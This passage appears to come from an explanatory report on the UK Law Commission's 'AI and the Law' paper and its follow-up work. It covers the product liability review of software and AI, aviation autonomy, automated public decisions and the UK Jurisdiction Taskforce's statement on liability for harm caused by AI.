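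Other coverage stayed closer to the body of the paper. MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI's impact on law, potential remedies* (2025) contrasted it with the Commission's usual papers, which contain proposals. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* and the law firm Wiggin's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI and the law* emphasised liability gaps. Another law firm, Hill Dickinson, used the paper in *Regulating artificial intelligence* (2025) to advise businesses to review their contracts and the quality of their training data.

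The headlines probably helped with the aim of raising awareness, since a question about robots' legal status attracts more readers than one about causation in negligence. They helped less in identifying the areas most in need of reform, because they drew attention to an option the Commission thought might be premature.

Detailed replies to the paper are much harder to find than summaries. Neither the Law Society, which represents solicitors, nor the Bar Council, which represents barristers, appears to have published one, and academics do not seem to have answered the paper at length on legal personality or the lack of proposals. The Commission set no questions and no deadline, so organisations that regularly answer its consultations had nothing specific to answer, which may be one reason for the lack of detailed replies. By contrast, the Commission's 2023 issues paper on criminal appeals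 received more than 150 responses.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026 is relevant to the debate about legal personality for AI, although it was not a reply to the Commission. If the Taskforce is right that English private law can already deal with most harm caused by AI, legal personality has fewer liability gaps to fill there.

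## What follow-up work did the paper foreshadow, and what has happened to it?

The Law Commission named two projects in the introduction to *AI and the Law*: one on aviation autonomy, which was already under way, and one on product liability, which was "pending" and would deal partly with AI. It wrote that AI might itself become the subject of a further project, for example on civil or criminal liability for what an AI system does or fails to do, or might come up within projects on other subjects. A review of intellectual property, for instance, would probably have to consider how far the law protects AI and its outputs.

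The Commission had decided on both named projects before the paper came out. Work on aviation began in September 2022. In February 2024 the Commission recommended a product liability project in its first consultation paper on aviation, and in April 2025 the Commissioners agreed to take one on. The Commission launched the product liability review on 31 July 2025, the day the AI paper came out, according to the law firm RPC's *Product liability consultation*.

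### Product liability

Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person does not have to prove fault. The claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused a personal injury or certain kinds of damage to property. A product is defective if, when it was supplied, it was less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The main defendant is the producer, usually the manufacturer. Parliament passed the Act to comply with a European directive of 1985. The Act was meant to make it simpler for consumers to get compensation, since they often know much less than the manufacturer about how a product works.

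The example of the cleaning robot that injures an infant shows how the Act differs from negligence. In negligence the family would probably lose, because the makers had taken all reasonable care. Under the Act, that care would not be a defence. The main question would be whether people are entitled to expect a household robot not to hurt a child, and the family would have a good argument that they are. But the makers could reply that no machine is perfectly safe, and if nobody can explain the accident, the family may struggle to prove that a defect caused it.

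The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including components. A robot is plainly goods, and faulty software inside it can make the whole robot defective. But the Commission doubted that the Act covers software on its own, because downloaded software has no physical form. The first item in the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) is whether the definition should include software "even if it is provided in an intangible format". Without a change, a family's rights could depend on whether a dangerous program came inside a machine or over the internet.

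In its Fourteenth Programme of September 2025, the Law Commission called the product liability project "overdue" and set five issues for it. Substantive work began that month. The team sent an informal questionnaire to interested groups, published terms of reference on 8 December 2025 and published a consultation paper on 8 October 2026, in autumn as planned. The project's web page, *Product liability*, lists the main provisional proposals, which are shown below beside the five issues.

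| Issue set in the programme | Present rule | Provisional proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "product" | Goods or electricity; doubtful for software without a physical medium | Include software and AI systems, however the customer receives them, and design features of online platforms |
| Ten-year "long-stop" | No claim more than ten years after supply | Restart the period when a producer substantially modifies the product; allow 25 years for latent harm |
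| "State of the art" defence | A safer product that comes out later does not by itself make an earlier one defective | Keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products |
| Claimants' difficulties with opaque technology | The claimant must prove both the defect and causation | A rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" where there are exceptional difficulties of evidence |
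| Definitions of "defect" and "damage" | Defect depends on the safety people are entitled to expect; damage means personal injury and some property damage | A clearer framework for defect; compensation for lost or corrupted data and for property in mixed private and professional use; new rules on psychiatric harm |

(The rule on later, safer products is the one the Commission described in its terms of reference. Lawyers more often use "state of the art" for a separate defence in the Act, which protects a producer when scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow producers of such goods to discover the defect.)

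The new definition of "product" would remove the doubt about software. It would make the most difference to purely digital systems, such as the diagnostic system in the AI paper. A patient harmed by that system could claim against the company that produced it without having to find out who had been careless. *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*, by the law firm Weightmans, noted that the review was important for healthcare, where the NHS and private practitioners are using more and more new technology.

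It is less clear how far up an AI supply chain liability would extend. The Commission has proposed adding fulfilment service providers (businesses that store, pack and send goods for sellers), online marketplaces and UK authorised representatives to the list of possible defendants. These additions are most useful when the manufacturer is abroad and hard to sue. They concern how products reach customers, not how companies build AI. The developer of a foundation model might be liable as the producer of a component, since the Act already treats components as products. A firm that only prepared training data would be harder to treat as a producer.

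The Law Commission gave three reasons why AI could make a defect difficult to prove. Even the developers may not understand why a system did something. The system's autonomy and adaptiveness make it hard to say what level of safety people are entitled to expect. And a fault may develop only after supply, when the present test no longer applies. A presumption of defect addresses the first problem most directly, because it makes the defendant, who is more likely to have the technical records, explain the system. In the robot case, the makers would have to show that the robot was not defective, so an unexplained accident would count against them instead of against the family. But the presumption's effect depends heavily on which difficulties of evidence are "exceptional". Opacity is normal in modern AI models, so a court could treat nearly every AI claim as exceptional, or hardly any.

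The proposals on time limits suit software that a company updates. If a producer substantially modifies a program nine years after first supplying it, the ten-year period would start again. The proposals suit a system that keeps learning in a customer's home less well, because its behaviour may change a great deal without the producer modifying anything.

Some of the problems that AI and the Law describes would remain even if these proposals were adopted. The Act provides compensation for injury and damage, not ordinary financial loss, and the main proposals would extend it only to particular kinds of harm, such as lost data. The investors who relied on an AI system's false statements would still need to sue in deceit, negligence or contract, or under another statute. The Act also does not help someone who wants to challenge an official decision.

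Several of the proposals resemble the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. As Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* explains, the directive treats software as a product and uses rebuttable presumptions to help consumers prove defect or causation. It also allows 25 years for claims over latent personal injury. Similar rules would be convenient for companies that sell in both markets, but the Commission's terms of reference also make promoting innovation a consideration in the review. They repeat the AI paper's point that insurers need clear rules.

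In the Budget of 28 October 2026, the government promised to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the consultation will build on the Commission's review, but that nobody has said which department will lead it or whether ministers have civil claims or duties on software companies in mind.

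The Commission will close its consultation on 14 January 2027 and expects to publish final recommendations late that year. Until Parliament acts on them, the 1987 definition stays as it is.

### Aviation autonomy

The aviation project deals directly with a question that comes up throughout the AI paper, which is who is responsible when a system does a job that the law gives to a person. Aviation law places many duties on a pilot or, for a drone, a remote pilot. If software flies the aircraft, those duties may apply to nobody, or to somebody who had no real control.

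The Civil Aviation Authority and the Department for Transport sponsored the project, with money from the Future Flight Challenge research programme. The project covers drones, air traffic management, and new aircraft such as electric ones that take off vertically and carry up to ten people on short trips. The team looked for laws that would prevent the safe use of autonomous systems, and for gaps and uncertainties in the law. According to the Law Commission, the team also considered who should be liable, in civil and criminal law, when a system does a job alone or with a person.

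Functions shared between a person and a system may be more difficult than fully automated ones. If a system directs aircraft entirely by itself, the law can place responsibility on the organisation that runs it. But an air traffic controller who follows a system's recommendation is still doing part of the job, and may have had only seconds to question the advice. The doctor and the immigration official in the AI paper face the same difficulty.

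The Commission consulted on drones and vertical take-off aircraft in February 2024 and on air traffic in April 2025, before the AI paper appeared. It published its final report in May 2026, slightly later than the planned "early 2026". It recorded the publication in its annual report the following month but did not summarise the recommendations on responsibility.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed the Commission's earlier report, provides a precedent. It generally protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way a car drives itself and places continuing duties on the company behind the system. Cars and aircraft both need official approval before use, so a regulator can decide in advance who will be responsible for a system. Most AI products, including household robots and chatbots, have no comparable approval process, so a solution for aviation would not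 easily transfer to them.

### Automated decisions by public authorities

The Fourteenth Programme contains a second project on AI, which the Law Commission did not mention in the AI paper. It concerns automated decision-making, in which public bodies, or others acting for them, make decisions with the help of algorithms or AI and with varying amounts of human involvement. The Commission wrote that developing a coherent legal framework for such decisions "can reasonably be described as the most significant current challenge in public law".

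Its reasons overlap with the public law part of the AI paper, but go further. There is no specific legal framework for the state's use of automated decisions, and judges developed public law to hold human officials to account. The Commission thought judicial review poorly suited to examining automated decisions. It also pointed out that nobody has settled whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function. That question must be answered before any of those in the AI paper's visa example, because if the statute requires a person to decide, an automated refusal is unlawful even if it is based on all the right facts and perfectly explained.

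The project is planned in two phases. In the first, the team will examine how far public law helps or hinders automated decision-making, and identify the important systems in use across government and the legal barriers they face. In the second, it will look for general solutions and work with particular departments on particular systems. The team may eventually recommend a single legal framework for all automated decisions, separate reforms for individual departments, or a guide to good practice. A framework in legislation could give people new rights to challenge decisions, whereas a guide would leave their rights much as they are and depend on departments to follow it.

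Work on the Law Commission's project on automated decisions had probably not formally started by June 2026. The project is missing from the table of public law projects in that month's annual report. The table includes a paused project and another that began only in February 2026, so it would almost certainly include this one if it were active. Alison Young, the Commissioner for public law, and Matthew Jolley, the Commission's Head of Legal, spoke about the subject at a conference in Malawi, and the Commission also presented at a roundtable of officials, academics and judges, but these events don't amount to starting the scoping phase.

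The paused project, on administrative review, would also deal with automation. Administrative review is the internal checking that public bodies do when someone disputes a decision. It settles many more immigration and social security claims than courts and tribunals do, and the Commission wants it to cope with the growing use of automation. The Commission expects to begin the project when it has the resources and has agreed terms of reference.

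Meanwhile, public authorities are using these systems. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The report's examples include the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The committee described the law on AI as "patchy and confused" and called for immediate government action.

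### Liability for AI in general

The possible project on civil or criminal liability for AI has not appeared. The ten projects in the Fourteenth Programme include neither it nor a project on AI and intellectual property. The new ministerial references in the 2025-26 annual report are on other subjects, namely transport for disabled people, consumer class actions, and farming and the environment in England.

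The introductory comment in that report could suggest otherwise, because the joint chief executives included "civil liability in the age of AI" in a list of subjects the Law Commission had examined during the year. They did not explain the phrase, and no project has that name. It could refer to the product liability project, which is about civil liability, was under way by then and does not otherwise appear in the list. It could also refer to the AI paper, since the chief executives were describing work that the Commission had "examined and published", and by March 2026 the product liability team had published little more than its questionnaire and terms of reference. But the AI paper also covers criminal and public law, so "civil liability" would be an odd description of it. Product liability seems slightly more likely, and neither reading would make the phrase an announcement of new work.

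The Commission hoped that others would also take up the questions in the AI paper. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has done the most on private law, through its legal statement of July 2026. It consulted on a draft until 13 February 2026. According to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*, the draft covered negligence by professionals, false statements by chatbots (including defamatory ones) and the application of the 1987 Act to AI.

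The Taskforce also considered how AI's lack of legal personality affects employers' liability. An employer is normally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, a rule called vicarious liability. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability for AI* reports the Taskforce's view that this rule cannot apply to an AI system doing an employee's job, because the rule depends on a wrong by another person and an AI system is not a person. If an employee uses AI negligently, the employer can still be liable for the employee's negligence. Replacing the employee with AI could therefore remove one route to compensation, although the employer itself might be negligent. HSF Kramer adds that the Taskforce did not discuss the Commission's suggestion of legal personality for AI.

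Unlike a Law Commission report, the statement sets out what the Taskforce thinks the law already is and does not propose reforms. It does not bind the courts. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises its main conclusion: the common law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI, with judges extending existing rules step by step to similar situations. If so, there is less need for a general project on civil liability. But judges can do this only when somebody brings a case, and they have less freedom with a statute. Although they can develop the idea of reasonable care, they cannot extend a statutory time limit from ten years to 25. Product liability was a sensible place for the Commission to start, because some of its problems need legislation.

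The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes within an AI supply chain. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, even though these users often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks or prevent harm. A contract that makes it clear who pays can still put the cost on the party least able to make the system safer. Whether the law should allow this is a policy question that a statement of existing law cannot resolve.

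Criminal liability has received much less attention. The Taskforce's statement covers only private law, and the three criminal law projects in the Fourteenth Programme are on consent, insanity and the desecration of corpses. The Commission has not announced any work on the gap in its own investor example, where no human has the guilty mind the offence requires.
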